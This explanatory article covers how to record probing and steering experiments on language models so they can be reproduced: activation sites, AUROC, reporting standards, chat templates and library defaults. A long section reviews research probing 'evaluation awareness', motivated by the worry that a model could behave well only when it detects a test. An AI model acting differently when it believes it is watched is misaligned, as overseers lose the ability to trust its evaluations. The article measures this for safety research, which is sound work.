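# How to record a probing or steering experiment so that others can reproduce and judge it

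## Probes, steering and the purpose of a record

Between the prompt and the answer, a language model computes thousands of vectors (lists of numbers), from which researchers can often read properties of the text or of the coming answer. A probing experiment reads these vectors, for example to test whether those for true statements differ from those for false ones. A steering experiment changes the vectors while the model runs to find out whether the output changes too. This work is recent and growing fast. *Taxonomy, Opportunities, and Challenges of Representation Engineering for Large Language Models* (Wehner, Abdelnabi and colleagues, 2025) surveys more than 130 papers on steering and related methods, and reports over 100 releases in the preceding year.

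Probing and steering experiments both involve many small choices, some of which can change the result. A record is the structured set of facts and files that researchers publish with an experiment so that others can rerun and judge it.

### One sentence through a transformer

A transformer, the architecture behind most current language models, starts from tokens, which are words, pieces of words and punctuation marks. A typical tokenizer, the program that divides text into tokens, would split "Rome is the capital of France." into seven, one for each of the six words and one for the full stop. Some models add a special start token, making eight. The model then looks up a vector for each token. In a mid-sized model, that vector might hold 4,096 numbers.

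The vectors now pass through a stack of layers, say 32. In each layer, an attention step brings information from other tokens into each token's vector, and then a small feed-forward network, usually called the MLP, processes each vector separately. Each step adds its output to the vector instead of overwriting it, and this running total is called the residual stream. Wehner and colleagues compare studying it to looking at a program's intermediate memory. After the last layer, the model converts the final token's vector into a score, called a logit, for each possible next token.

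An activation is the vector at one place in this process, for one token. The survey's notation identifies it by the layer, the component within the layer (the residual stream, the MLP output, a single attention head) and the token position. With 32 layers, the seven-token sentence has 224 residual-stream vectors, counting only those at the ends of layers. If a paper reports only that it used "the activations of the sentence", the reader can't tell which vectors were used, or whether or how they were averaged.

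The choice among these candidates also matters. In models that generate text from left to right, attention only runs backwards, so the vector at "capital" contains no information about "France". A truth probe at that token cannot distinguish this sentence from "Rome is the capital of Italy", but a probe at the full stop might be able to. The site is the exact place where an experimenter reads or changes activations (layer, position within the layer, and tokens).

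### Reading a direction and adding one

A probe is a simple classifier that predicts a label from an activation. Most are linear. Write h for the activation, w for a vector of weights of the same length, and b for a single number, the bias. The score is

s = w·h + b

where w·h means multiplying the two vectors entry by entry and adding up the products. Shrink the activation to three numbers for illustration: with h = (2, −1, 0.5), w = (1, 0.5, −2) and b = 0.2, the score is 2 − 0.5 − 1 + 0.2 = 0.7. A positive score means the probe predicts "true", a negative one "false". Researchers commonly fit w and b by logistic regression, which also turns the score into a probability; 0.7 becomes about 0.67. The vector w is a direction in activation space, and the probe measures how far along it an activation lies.

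There is a cheaper way to get a direction, with no fitting at all. Average the activations of the positive examples, average those of the negative examples, and subtract:

v = (mean of positives) − (mean of negatives)

Suppose the positive activations are (3, 1) and (1, 3), and the negative ones are (0, 1) and (2, −1). The averages are (2, 2) and (1, 0), so the mean-difference direction is v = (1, 2). If the examples come as contrast pairs, inputs that differ in the property under study and as little else as possible, then averaging the differences within pairs gives the same v. *Kernelized Activation Steering* (Abdullaev, Pham and colleagues, 2026) points out that this method misses any difference between classes that have the same average and differ only in spread or shape, because v is then zero, however distinct the classes are.

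Steering puts a direction back into the model. At a chosen site the experimenter replaces the activation h with

h' = h + αv

and lets the remaining layers run on the altered vector. The steering coefficient α sets how much of v to add, and a negative α pushes the other way. In the standard version every activation at the site moves by the same amount in the same direction, whatever the input. (The coefficient means little unless the reader also knows how long v is: doubling v and halving α gives the identical experiment.)

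A steering result needs evidence from the model's output. A linear probe applied at the same site after steering gives the score w·(h + αv) + b, which equals the old score plus α(w·v). Unless w and v are at right angles, the score changes by this fixed amount on every input, even if the model writes exactly what it would have written without steering. A rise in the score therefore doesn't show that steering affected the output.

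### AUROC in nine comparisons

Many probing papers summarise performance as AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the chance that the probe scores a random positive example above a random negative one, counting a tie as half. If three true statements score 2.1, 0.9 and 0.4, and three false ones score 0.6, −0.3 and −1.2, there are nine ways to pair a true statement with a false one. The true statement scores higher in every pair except 0.4 and 0.6, so the AUROC is 8/9, or about 0.89. Chance performance gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

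AUROC depends only on how the probe ranks the examples, so unlike accuracy, it does not depend on the threshold between "true" and "false". With a threshold of zero, the probe above gets five of six right. Adding 1 to all six scores, as a change in b would, lowers accuracy to four of six but leaves the AUROC at 0.89. A high AUROC therefore does not show that a probe is ready to use as a detector, because a detector needs a threshold, which someone has to choose using data.

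### What a record is for

People want a record for three different reasons, and what satisfies one of them may do little for the others.

The most modest form of reproduction is rerunning the same analysis on the same data. For that, a reader needs files more than explanations: the exact model weights, the code, the examples and the random seeds. If the rerun gives a different number, something in the record is missing or wrong. A matching number shows that the original team reported its computation correctly, which is useful but reveals little about language models in general.

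To repeat an experiment on new data or another model, readers need to know how the team chose its settings. "Layer 20" identifies a layer in the original model, but its equivalent in another model could be the twentieth layer, the layer five-eighths of the way up, or whichever layer does best on a validation set. In *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, Trott (2025) asks what could justify carrying a finding from one model to another. He looked for attention heads that attend to the immediately preceding token, using nine random seeds at each of four sizes of Pythia, a family of small open models. The heads tended to appear at about the same stage of training, after roughly 1,000 steps, but their position in the network varied considerably more. His evidence concerns attention heads in models of at most 410 million parameters, so it doesn't settle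 anything about probe directions in large models. It is still a good reason to record how the team chose a layer as well as which layer it chose.

(On vocabulary: Lan, Oozeer and colleagues, whose paper comes up below, use "replication" for conducting the exact same study and "reproduction" for conducting it under varied conditions. The two words are easy to swap, and a record is clearer if it just describes what somebody did.)

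Readers also need to judge whether the claim follows from the result, and they may accept every number and still disagree. If a vector reliably makes a model write code, that doesn't show that the vector is the model's representation of coding. The survey by Wehner and colleagues cites work that found 800 mutually perpendicular vectors that all steered a model towards writing code. Similarly, if steering makes a model more honest on a benchmark, a reader would want to know whether it also made the model worse at everything else. The survey found that only 35% of papers report any change in the model's capabilities. Rerunning the experiments in the other 65% would not supply this measurement unless somebody added it.

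*Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (Lan, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) describes an invented case in which a claim fails even though the experiment is rerun successfully. (Mechanistic interpretability is the study of the algorithms inside neural networks.) Researchers claim to have found the components a medical model uses to flag heart attacks. They use activation patching, which means copying activations from a run on one prompt into a run on an altered prompt to see whether the original answer returns. Auditors fix the model checkpoint, tokenizer, seeds, hardware and code version. They also repeat the main plots with fresh seeds and equivalent prompts, and get similar effects.

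The auditors then notice that the study measured success only by the probability of the label "urgent". When they instead compute the gap between the logits for "urgent" and "non urgent", several supposedly important components show almost no effect, or a negative one. This case is hypothetical, so it can't show how often this happens, but it illustrates that auditors need the definition of the metric and enough access to compute another one.

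### Precedents

Biologists faced a similar problem with microarrays, which measure the activity of thousands of genes in one experiment. The resulting table of numbers is hard to interpret without knowing how the lab produced it. In 2001 the Microarray Gene Expression Data Society published a list of what to report, called the Minimum Information About a Microarray Experiment (MIAME). *The Genopolis Microarray Database* summarises the list as covering the experimental design, the factors under study, the organism, the measurement platform and the protocols for handling samples and data.

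MIAME spread largely because journals enforced it. In *On the MIAME Standards and Central Repositories of Microarray Data*, Oliver (2003) announced that the journal *Comparative and Functional Genomics* would make compliance mandatory, except for papers that use a microarray only to pick out one or a few genes and then validate the choice by much deeper analysis. Ball, Brazma and colleagues (2004), in *Microarray Data Standards*, stated the underlying principle that authors must release data in a form that lets others independently evaluate the basic conclusions. By 2009, most scientific journals required the guidelines and the major repositories supported them, according to Brazma's review that year, *Minimum Information About a Microarray Experiment (MIAME)*, which also covers where MIAME failed.

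Some descriptions complied with the general standard but were still unusable to specialists, a shortcoming especially relevant to probing. Zimmermann, Schildknecht and colleagues (2006) complained in *MIAME/Plant* that the standard covered mostly technical matters and largely left out what a plant biologist needs to make sense of the data, such as growth conditions and harvesting time. They proposed an extension for plants.

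In machine learning, a datasheet for a dataset describes where the data came from, how its makers collected it and what it is suitable for. A model card describes a trained model, including its intended uses and limits. NeurIPS, one of the largest machine-learning conferences, drew on both when it introduced a checklist for submitted papers (NeurIPS, 2021). It still requires the checklist and points authors to both templates (NeurIPS, 2026).

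The current NeurIPS checklist has 16 items, and NeurIPS desk-rejects any paper submitted without it. Authors answer each item yes, no or not applicable. A "no" is acceptable if they justify it. In several items that apply directly to probing papers, NeurIPS asks whether authors give enough information to reproduce the main results, provide code and data with the exact command and environment, and specify data splits and hyperparameters and how they chose them. Authors must also state what their error bars capture, for example variation between random seeds or train/test splits.

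None of the 16 items in the NeurIPS checklist mentions a layer or a token position. A paper could describe a logistic-regression probe on layer 20, an 80/20 split, a penalty on large weights chosen by cross-validation, and error bars over five seeds. Its authors could in good faith answer "yes" to the questions on training details and error bars, and readers would still not know whether the probe used the last token of the prompt or an average over the whole answer. On a strict reading, the general item on reproducibility covers this, since nobody can reproduce the result without the token position. But that item only helps if the authors notice the omission, and a choice made in one line of code is easy to miss. A patient reader could recover it from released code, which NeurIPS encourages but does not require.

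### The call for auditable interpretability

Lan and colleagues want the field to go further, and they cite MIAME as a precedent. They open with a real case in which two peer-reviewed studies reached contradictory conclusions about the internal mechanism behind the same behaviour. A third paper later found that both were partly right, but that they could not be compared because of how each had run its experiments.

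Their remedy is mostly institutional. They propose a public platform where researchers post critiques, negative results and replications that would not make papers on their own. They also propose guidelines that the community would draw from this material, and tools that trace which evidence each claim depends on. This is a position paper, and the platform has no users yet. Its specific advice is deliberately broad, such as following a probe with a causal intervention or evaluating steering on diverse benchmarks. The advice is sensible, but an author could follow all of it without reporting the token position.

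They also address the objection that it is too early to standardise a field whose methods change so quickly. They answer that general techniques such as patching and steering are likely to last even as particular versions come and go, and that starting later would leave a much larger mess to organise. They ask for minimal requirements that stay open to revision. They also warn that passing a checklist can give a study a "false sense of rigor", so a pass should count as one consideration among many. The heart-attack example illustrates this, since that study would have passed any check that tested only whether its numbers could be reproduced.

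Lan and colleagues wrote in 2026 that they knew of no approach to auditing interpretability research that was both widely accepted and consistently enforced. The NeurIPS checklist for that year is compulsory but generic. NeurIPS also has a 2026 reproducibility challenge, through which authors can bring reproducibility papers from the journal TMLR to a wider audience. This gives researchers a reason to repeat an experiment, but it doesn't tell the original team what to record. For now, a team that wants to publish a good probing record has to choose which fields to include, and the best guide is evidence about which omissions change a result.

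## How much unreported choices change a result

Noël (preprint, August 2026) measured this directly for probes of evaluation awareness. A model is evaluation-aware if it can tell a test from ordinary use. Safety researchers worry that such a model could behave well only during tests. Asking the model whether it can tell the difference is unreliable, so some researchers look for the distinction in its activations.

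In *Probing Evaluation Awareness of Language Models*, Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues (2025) introduced the method that the later studies follow. They built a mean-difference direction from prompts about testing and prompts about deployment, then used it to score separate prompts. The later studies score 400 prompts from the Situational Awareness Dataset, half labelled "evaluation" and half "deployment". Each layer gives one AUROC, and researchers usually report the best.

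### Two studies and two trends

In *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* (2025), Chaudhary, Su and colleagues applied this method to 15 models with 0.27 to 70 billion parameters. They concluded that evaluation awareness grows with model size along a power law. The correlation between score and size in their data is +0.60.

*Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models* (Manek, 2026) tested 11 models and found no such law. In the Qwen 2.5 family, the AUROC rose to 0.792 at 3 billion parameters, fell to 0.690 at 7 billion and then partly recovered. In Gemma 2, it fell steadily from 0.756 at 2 billion to 0.586 at 27 billion, so the largest of the three Gemma models appeared the least aware of evaluation.

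The two studies tested mostly different models, which could explain their disagreement. Noël asked whether the wording of the prompts used to derive the direction could alone produce either trend.

### Thirty-six framings of the same text

Noël wrote six passages telling a model that it is in an evaluation and six telling it that it is in deployment, and put them around identical task text. Pairing every evaluation passage with every deployment passage gives 36 framings, which the preprint calls wrappers. For each framing, and for each of four Qwen2.5 models, Noël computed a direction at every layer and scored the 400 items with it. The final statistic is the largest distance from 0.5 that the AUROC reaches at any layer, so an AUROC of 0.711 counts as 0.211. (An AUROC of 0.289 would count as 0.211 too, because the method ignores which class scores higher.)

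The correlation between this statistic and model size ranged from −0.99 to +0.94 depending on the framing, with 21 positive values and 15 negative. Three framings show how this happens. They use the same evaluation passage, about a supervised trial that an oversight team is watching, and differ only in the deployment passage.

| Deployment passage | 0.5B | 1.5B | 3B | 7B | Correlation with size |
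|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| An agent partway through a user's job | 0.170 | 0.176 | 0.189 | 0.217 | +0.94 |
| A production service answering an app's requests | 0.158 | 0.170 | 0.247 | 0.130 | −0.02 |
| A private everyday chat | 0.242 | 0.187 | 0.186 | 0.188 | −0.82 |

A team would have honestly reported that evaluation awareness grows with scale if it happened to write the agent passage, and the opposite if it wrote the chat passage.

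Correlations over four points are often large by chance, so the range alone doesn't prove much. Noël therefore split the scoring items into random halves 20 times and fitted the trend with size separately on each half. Across the 36 framings, the slopes from the two halves correlated at 0.776, or 0.874 after a standard correction for using half the items. This suggests that the trend depends mostly on the framing rather than on which items were in the test.

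Noël also divided the variance in the scores among its sources. Differences between the models accounted for 0.8%. Most of the rest came from the interaction between model and framing, meaning that a framing that raises one model's score may lower another's. A comparison between models can therefore change with the framing, which would not happen if framings moved all the scores up or down together.

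### Twelve pipelines from one description

Even with the prompts fixed, a methods section can leave a lot open. Noël wrote twelve pipelines that all fitted one published description, and the choice of pipeline accounted for 27.5% of the variance. None of the choices behind this looks important enough to report:

- **Which layers to include.** The statistic is a maximum, so including or leaving out the first and last layers changes what it can pick from. Noël at one point advised leaving them out, then tested the advice on new framings, couldn't tell whether it helped or hurt, and withdrew it.
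- **Whether the start token and whitespace tokens count.** When a pipeline averages over all tokens in a prompt, these enter the average along with the words. Models can also differ here without warning: the 32-billion-parameter OLMo-2 model does not add a start token, while its smaller siblings do.
- **Whether to cut long prompts short.** Truncation removes tokens from the average, and only for some items.
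- **How the file marks the end of a line.** Windows and Unix do this with different characters, and a tokenizer may turn them into different tokens. During Noël's own project, Windows line endings survived a trip through a spreadsheet format and reversed the sign of a headline result.

To reproduce Manek's published scores, Noël had to match three conventions that the paper did not state: the token filter, the line endings and the lack of truncation. Three of the four models then scored within 0.002 of the published value.

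Chaudhary and colleagues tried three chat templates (the markup that separates a user's turn from the model's) on one model, GPT-OSS-20B. The default template gave a substantially higher peak than the other two, which they took as a reason to use it. According to an unsigned blog post, *Hidden Evaluation Awareness*, they also kept an instruction to classify the text as "testing" or "deployment" in place during scoring, whereas Nguyen and colleagues dropped it at that stage.

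### Why more test items don't help

When a measurement is noisy, the obvious remedy is to collect more data. Whether this works depends on where the noise comes from, which is the subject of generalizability theory, a branch of psychological measurement. Psychologists usually apply it to people whom several raters score on several tasks. Hass, Rivera and Silvia (2018), in *On the Dependability and Feasibility of Layperson Ratings of Divergent Thinking*, for example, used it to find out how many untrained raters and how many tasks a creativity test needs. In Noël's version the models take the place of the people, and the framings take the place of the raters. The reliability of a comparison between models is then

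Eρ²(k, n) = σ²m / (σ²m + σ²mw/k + σ²mi/n + σ²res/kn)

where k is the number of framings and n the number of item blocks. A block is a batch of scoring items, since a single item has no AUROC. The other terms are variances:

- σ²m is the variance between models that would remain after averaging over all possible framings and items. This is the signal.
- σ²mw is the variance from the interaction of model and framing. Averaging over k framings divides it by k.
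- σ²mi is the variance from the interaction of model and items, which averaging over n blocks divides by n.
- σ²res is whatever is left, including the three-way interaction, and it shrinks with both.

An Eρ² of 1 means that another team, with other framings and other items, would find the same differences between models. By convention 0.80 is good enough, and Hass and colleagues call anything above it excellent. *Beyond classical metrics*, a paper on the theory's use in psychophysiology, explains that Eρ² counts only variance specific to the thing being compared as error. The formula therefore has no term for framings that raise or lower every model's score equally. A separate coefficient, Φ, is used for absolute claims such as "this model scores 0.21". It counts those shared shifts as error too, so it is never higher than Eρ².

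Noël's published figures are enough to work an example. In units where σ²m is 1, they imply that σ²mw is about 45, σ²mi about 3.4 and σ²res about 33. For one framing and four item blocks,

Eρ² = 1 / (1 + 45 + 3.4/4 + 33/4) = 1/55.1 ≈ 0.018

which is the preprint's headline value. For nine framings and the same four blocks,

Eρ² = 1 / (1 + 45/9 + 3.4/4 + 33/36) = 1/7.8 ≈ 0.13

Other combinations follow in the same way.

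| Framings (k) | Item blocks (n) | Eρ² |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.012 |
| 1 | 4 | 0.018 |
| 1 | unlimited | 0.022 |
| 9 | 4 | 0.13 |
| 36 | 4 | 0.30 |
| unlimited | 4 | 0.54 |
| 300 | 100 | 0.84 |

(The three variances are back-calculations and only approximate. They assume that the preprint's limit of 0.541, for unlimited framings, holds n at four. This appears to be right, because the same values then give 0.012 for a single block, and the preprint reports 0.012 for these models in a separate table.)

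With one framing, an unlimited supply of items raises reliability only from 0.018 to 0.022. It removes the last two terms in the denominator, but the 45 stays because nothing divides it. Adding framings raises reliability much more, but only up to a limit. If n stays at four, the item term alone is 0.85, while a coefficient of 0.80 allows a total error of only 0.25. To reach 0.80, a team would need more items as well as far more framings, and the design in the last row of the table, with 300 framings, is hardly practical.

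Noël recommends only about nine framings, but this assumes that the true differences between models are as large as the spread in the published scores. In the units above, that makes σ²m about 27 instead of 1. But each published score came from a single contrast set, so the spread already includes some of the interaction that the formula counts as error. Nine is therefore probably too few for these models. When Noël analysed the evaluation and deployment passages separately instead of as pairs, the requirement was 56 evaluation passages.

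Anand (2026), in *Ask Which, Not How Good*, another single-author preprint, applied this kind of formula to benchmarks on which a language model grades the answers of others, and found the same ceiling. On MT-Bench, reaching a coefficient of 0.75 took 30 questions with two judges or 77 with one. No number of questions was enough to reach 0.80 with one judge.

### What a meaningless direction scores

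A statistic of 0.2 is evidence that a model represents something about evaluation only if a direction with no such content would score much lower. Noël checked this in two ways.

One check left the language models out entirely. A classifier that saw only which words each scoring item contained, using 725 word features, predicted the labels with an AUROC of 0.993 on items outside its training data. With shuffled labels it managed 0.515, and the length of the text alone gave 0.595. Words like "choice" and "would" marked one class, and "write" and "message" the other. Many of the items on one side are multiple-choice questions, while those on the other are ordinary requests, so any direction that picks up on format will separate them. (The word classifier trained on these labels and the probe did not, so 0.993 is not a score that the probe should have matched.)

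In *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, Devbunova (2026) reached a similar conclusion with a probe on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The probe learned to separate benchmark questions from chat messages. When Devbunova had another model rewrite chat messages in benchmark format, the probe labelled 94.5% of them as evaluation. Training the probe on data in which both formats appeared under both labels reduced this to 7.2%. This result also comes from one author and one model, but it doesn't depend on Noël's framings or scoring items.

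Noël's other check adapted the control task, in which a probe is trained on meaningless labels. The published direction is an average of differences within contrast pairs. Noël gave each difference a random sign before averaging, which keeps the prompts, pooling and choice of layer the same but destroys the direction's meaning. Repeating this 200 times gives a floor, the score the procedure produces when the direction carries no information about evaluation.

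Across four of Manek's models, the floor ranged from 70% to 116% of the published value. It is this high partly because the statistic takes the best of many layers and counts a separation in either direction.

Manek's released notebook contains two ways of rendering the prompts, with no record of which one produced the published numbers. The smallest Qwen2.5 model has a published score of 0.211. This is two standard deviations above the floor of 0.148 under one rendering, but indistinguishable from the floor of 0.206 under the other. The choice of rendering also changes which models appear to be evaluation-aware. One of the four models exceeds its floor by two standard deviations under the first rendering, two others do so under the second, and none does so under both.

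### Reanalysing the two studies

Noël could revisit the earlier results because both groups had released files. Manek's release included the direction vectors and the contrast set, so Noël could compute the floor with the original prompts.

The scaling result of Chaudhary and colleagues held after the one correction that Noël could apply. Larger models have more layers, and a maximum over more layers tends to be higher, which alone could make scores rise with model size. Noël estimated this advantage for each of the 15 models and subtracted it. At the median it made up 30% of the reported score, but it barely grew with model size, and the correlation with size fell only from +0.60 to +0.56. Noël did not run the more demanding sign-flip test, because it would have needed the group's contrast sets and new runs of all 15 models, the largest with 70 billion parameters.

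Manek's main claim was that in Qwen 2.5 and Gemma 2, the best layer moves from late in the small models to early in the large ones. Noël could not confirm or refute this in the reanalysis, because AUROC is nearly flat across many layers and small changes in the data can move the maximum a long way. When Noël resampled the scoring items, the position of the best layer varied by 26% of the network at the median and 83% in the worst case. Noël suggests reporting how often each layer scores best under resampling.

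The two groups' results agree for the 32-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 model. Chaudhary and colleagues found a peak at layer 2, and Manek reported a relative depth of 0.031, which is also layer 2 in a 64-layer network. This agreement is weak evidence for the claim because both groups used the same 400 scoring items, so any quirk of those items would have affected both results.

The evidence does not settle why the two groups found opposite trends. Noël attributes the difference to framing, and the 36 framings do show that wording can produce either sign. But both groups say they took their contrast set from Nguyen and colleagues, so they did not choose different wordings for it. Their surrounding instructions or templates may have differed, and their models certainly did, as Noël acknowledges.

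Two of the released files of per-layer scores store layers and items in the opposite order from the rest. Reading them as they are reproduces the published figure, but swapping the order to match the other files does not. The sign of the trend with size depends on which reading is right. Noël takes no position and has contacted both groups, but neither appears to have replied publicly so far.

### How far the numbers carry

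Noël's study is a single-author preprint, and its main design includes only four models from one family. Noël repeated the crossed design on two other families to see whether the results would hold.

| Family | Sizes | Range of correlations | Variance due to the model | Eρ² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 | 4 | −0.99 to +0.94 | 0.8% | 0.012 |
| Qwen3 | 6 | −0.62 to +1.00 | 3.2% | 0.067 |
| OLMo-2 | 4 | −0.84 to +1.00 | 13.1% | 0.263 |

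In all three families, the framing can reverse the trend, and the interaction between model and framing is larger than the differences between models. But the model's share of the variance is about 16 times larger in OLMo-2 than in Qwen2.5, and 83% of the framings give a positive trend in OLMo-2, compared with 58% in Qwen2.5. For OLMo-2, ten framings would be enough to reach a reliability of 0.80 without any generous assumption. The 0.8% figure therefore describes four Qwen2.5 models and should not be generalized to all probing.

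Another limit is that Noël wrote all the framings. The variance they produce depends on how much they differ from each other, and a narrower set would probably have made the models look more comparable. Anand's study of judges indicates how much the choice of set can matter. Dropping three of the nine judges, one of them deliberately weak, raised the single-judge ceiling on MT-Bench from 0.600 to 0.798. The extremes of −0.99 and +0.94 are also the lowest and highest correlations from 36 attempts, although the others are widely spread too.

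One of Noël's tests of whether a framing's trend was stable had a pass mark of 0.75, and the result was 0.700. After seeing the data, Noël replaced the test with a more favourable one, and the result changed from a fail to a pass. Noël discloses this in the preprint and now bases the conclusion on the 0.874 correlation between halves.

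## Recording the model and the software

To match Manek's scores, Noël had to recover conventions in the software around the models, such as the line endings and the token filter. A record that gives only a model's name would omit all of these conventions, and the name doesn't identify exactly which model was used.

Most developers of open models publish them on Hugging Face, where a name such as "Llama 3.1 8B Instruct" points to a repository, a folder that holds the weights, the tokenizer and the chat template. The owner can edit this folder at any time, and each edit creates a commit with its own 40-character hash. A script that doesn't specify a commit normally gets the latest one. According to the page *transformer_lens.model_bridge.bridge module*, TransformerLens, a library for reading and changing activations, accepts a revision when it loads a model but doesn't require one. The settings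 listed in PyPI's *lmprobe Language Model Probe Library*, the page for a tool that fits probes, include the batch size and the random seed but no revision, so reporting all of them still wouldn't identify which version of the model was used.

Owners do make such edits. In the Hugging Face discussion *new tokenizer contains the cutoff date and today date by default*, yuchenlin reported that the maintainers had changed the chat template a few days earlier. By default, it now added a system message (text placed before the user's first message) with the cutoff date and the current date. In *Apply chat template function strange behaviour*, a discussion rstaruch opened, a user traced the same addition in Llama 3.1 70B Instruct to a commit about tool use and went back to an earlier version. Two teams working a week apart could therefore report the same model name but have used different prompts.

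Three other mix-ups are just as quiet, because the vectors keep the same length and the code runs without an error:

- **Base or instruction-tuned.** Developers usually release a model both as a base model, which continues text, and in a version trained to follow instructions. A probe fitted on one will produce scores on the other.
- **Adapters.** An adapter is a small file of weight changes that a program applies on top of a base model. If the script doesn't load it, the experiment runs on the unmodified model. The adapter needs its own revision, along with that of the base.
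- **Tokenizer.** A script can load the tokenizer from a different repository or commit than the weights. If the two versions split a word differently, every later token moves.

### One question, two prompts

Meta documents two prompt formats for Llama 3.1. The base model gets a start token and then the text. The instruction-tuned model gets a system message, the user's question and an opening for the assistant's answer, with special markers around each part. The table gives the position of every token, counting from zero, for the question "What is the capital of France?" It assumes the system block takes 30 tokens.

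| Token | Plain format | Chat format |
|---|---|---|
| Start token | 0 | 0 |
| System block: markers, two dates, "You are a helpful assistant" | – | 1–30 |
| Markers, role name and blank line that open the user's turn | – | 31–34 |
| What | 1 | 35 |
| is | 2 | 36 |
| the | 3 | 37 |
| capital | 4 | 38 |
| of | 5 | 39 |
| France | 6 | 40 |
| ? | 7 | 41 |
| Marker that ends the user's turn | – | 42 |
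| Markers, role name and blank line that open the assistant's turn | – | 43–46 |

The chat format moves every token of the question 34 positions later. A probe at position 6 reads "France" in the plain format and a piece of the system block in the chat format. A probe at the last token reads the question mark in the plain format and a blank line in the chat format. If the probe averages over all tokens, the question supplies seven of eight vectors in the plain format but seven of 47 in the chat format. Even a probe that correctly locates "France" will read a different vector, because attention has brought in information from the 34 additional tokens.

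The system block can also change from one day to the next. SambaNova's documentation page *Chat templates* quotes the template of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, in which the "today" date is always 26 July 2024 unless the user sets another. A template for a derivative of Llama 3.2 on Hugging Face inserts the actual date if the software has a function for it, and otherwise uses 26 July 2024. According to Hugging Face's *Transformers documentation*, this function returns the current date and time. In the discussion that rstaruch opened, a member of Meta's Llama organisation also describes the date as automatic, but one user objected that it was November and they still got July. That user's software may have lacked the date function, in which case the prompt's text depends partly on the library version.

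A changed date is hard to notice afterwards. If both dates take the same number of tokens, all positions line up, and the difference shows only in the text or the token IDs. Authors can avoid this by setting the date themselves, which both templates allow. They should also save at least one complete prompt as the model received it, as text and as token IDs, so that readers don't have to reconstruct it from the template and the system message.

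Recording token IDs also lets readers spot a doubled start token. docs.rs' *hf chat template* warns that some templates already include the start token, and a tokenizer with default settings may then add a second, which shifts every later token by one position. TransformerLens adds a start token by default to any text it tokenizes. *Coverage for transformer_lens/HookedTransformer.py*, its annotated source code, explains that attention heads often use the first position as a resting place and lose information about any word there.

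Padding causes a similar error when several prompts run together. The program adds dummy tokens to the shorter prompts until all have the same length. If the two prompts above share a batch, the plain one gets 39 dummy tokens. If they go on the right, a "last token" probe that reads the final position without checking for padding will read a dummy token. If they go on the left, "France" moves from position 6 to position 45. A record should give the padding side and state whether the code masks padding when it picks or averages tokens.

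### Libraries that change the weights

Until 2026, TransformerLens also altered a model's weights by default when loading it. These edits make some analyses easier and preserve the predicted probabilities in the models they suit, but they can change the activations that a probe reads.

Folding and centring both rely on a step called LayerNorm. Before each attention or MLP step, LayerNorm subtracts the mean of the residual vector's entries, divides by their spread, multiplies each entry by a learned scale and adds a learned offset. Folding moves the scale and offset into the weights of the next step. Centring removes the mean from everything the model adds to the residual stream, since LayerNorm would subtract it anyway.

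| Change on loading | Effect on activations | Effect on a mean-difference direction |
|---|---|---|
| Folding LayerNorm | The normalised vector loses its learned scale and offset; the residual stream stays the same | On normalised vectors, each entry is divided by its scale |
| Centring the weights that write to the residual stream | Each residual vector loses its mean | The direction loses its mean |
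| Centring the output weights | All logits for a prediction shift by one amount; the residual stream stays the same | None |
| Folding value biases (constants inside attention heads) | The vector inside each head shifts by a constant | None, but a probe's bias no longer fits |

The probe from the introduction, with h = (2, −1, 0.5), w = (1, 0.5, −2) and b = 0.2, gave a score of 0.7. The mean of h is 0.5, so centring turns h into (1.5, −1.5, 0), and the score becomes 1.5 − 0.75 + 0.2 = 0.95. Centring subtracts the mean of h times the sum of the probe's weights from the score, so it doesn't affect a probe whose weights sum to zero. For other probes, centring can reorder the examples, because the mean differs between inputs, and so change the AUROC as well as the accuracy. The effect is often small in trained models, because their residual vectors often have a small mean, but this should be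 checked.

Folding the learned scale into the weights can change the direction a probe finds. Suppose that two classes differ by (1, 1) before the scale is applied, and that the scale is (2, 0.5). A team using the raw weights finds the direction (2, 0.5), while a team using folded weights finds (1, 1). The cosine between them is about 0.86 (1 would mean the same direction). Folding affects only probes on the normalised vector, but "the input to the MLP" in a paper can refer to either that vector or the residual stream.

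*TransformerLens 3.0* (Larson, 17 April 2026) announced that the library's new loader keeps the raw weights, with a compatibility mode for users who want the old behaviour. TransformerLens' *TransformerBridge Compatibility Mode* recommends the mode for analysing the length of residual vectors and advises against it for matching Hugging Face's logits. The old loader also still works in version 3, so the record has to name the loader and its settings as well as the version for readers to know which weights a team used.

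The record should give the settings that took effect, which may differ from those in the script. For OLMo 2 models, the old loader turns off folding and the centring of residual-stream weights even when the user asks for them, and only logs a warning. Llama and many other recent models use RMSNorm, which doesn't subtract the mean, so centring their residual stream could change what they compute. According to the `transformer_lens.weight_processing` module, folding still works for RMSNorm if the user disables two of its sub-steps. The simplest check is to save the activation of one known token at the chosen site, so that others can compare theirs with it before they fit anything.

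### Why the same input gives different numbers

Computers round after arithmetic operations, so the order in which numbers are added can change the total. The bfloat16 format, common for language models, keeps only eight significant binary digits. Between 256 and 512, it can represent only even numbers. Adding 1 to 256 gives 256, and adding another 1 still gives 256. But if the two ones are added first, the total is 258.

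Each entry of an activation comes from sums of thousands of products, which a graphics processor divides among many units working in parallel. How it divides them can depend on the batch size, the chip, the attention implementation and the kernel (the low-level routine that does the arithmetic). Inference engines, the programs that run models quickly, use different kernels and batch requests differently. As a result, the same prompt can produce slightly different activations when run alone and when run in a batch of 32, even with identical weights. Processors usually keep running totals at higher precision than bfloat16, so real discrepancies are much smaller than in the example.

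Small errors can grow in a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only a few of its many sub-networks. If two sub-networks have nearly equal scores, a rounding error can change which one the model uses. TransformerLens' *Special Cases* reports that for one such model, Mixtral, in half precision, the absolute errors in the logits had a standard deviation of about 0.002 compared with the default implementation. This test compares two implementations, so it doesn't isolate the effect of batch size, and an error in a logit doesn't translate directly into one in a probe score.

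An error of that size would rarely change the ranking, so it would rarely change the AUROC. Among the six statements scored in the introduction, the closest true and false ones score 0.4 and 0.6, so errors below 0.1 in each score can't reverse their order. The score nearest to zero is −0.3, so errors below 0.3 can't change the accuracy at a threshold of zero. Smaller errors can change a deployed detector's decisions, because among a million messages some will score almost exactly at the threshold. Its developers can run it on a few hundred examples at two batch sizes and report the largest change in score and the number of decisions that changed.

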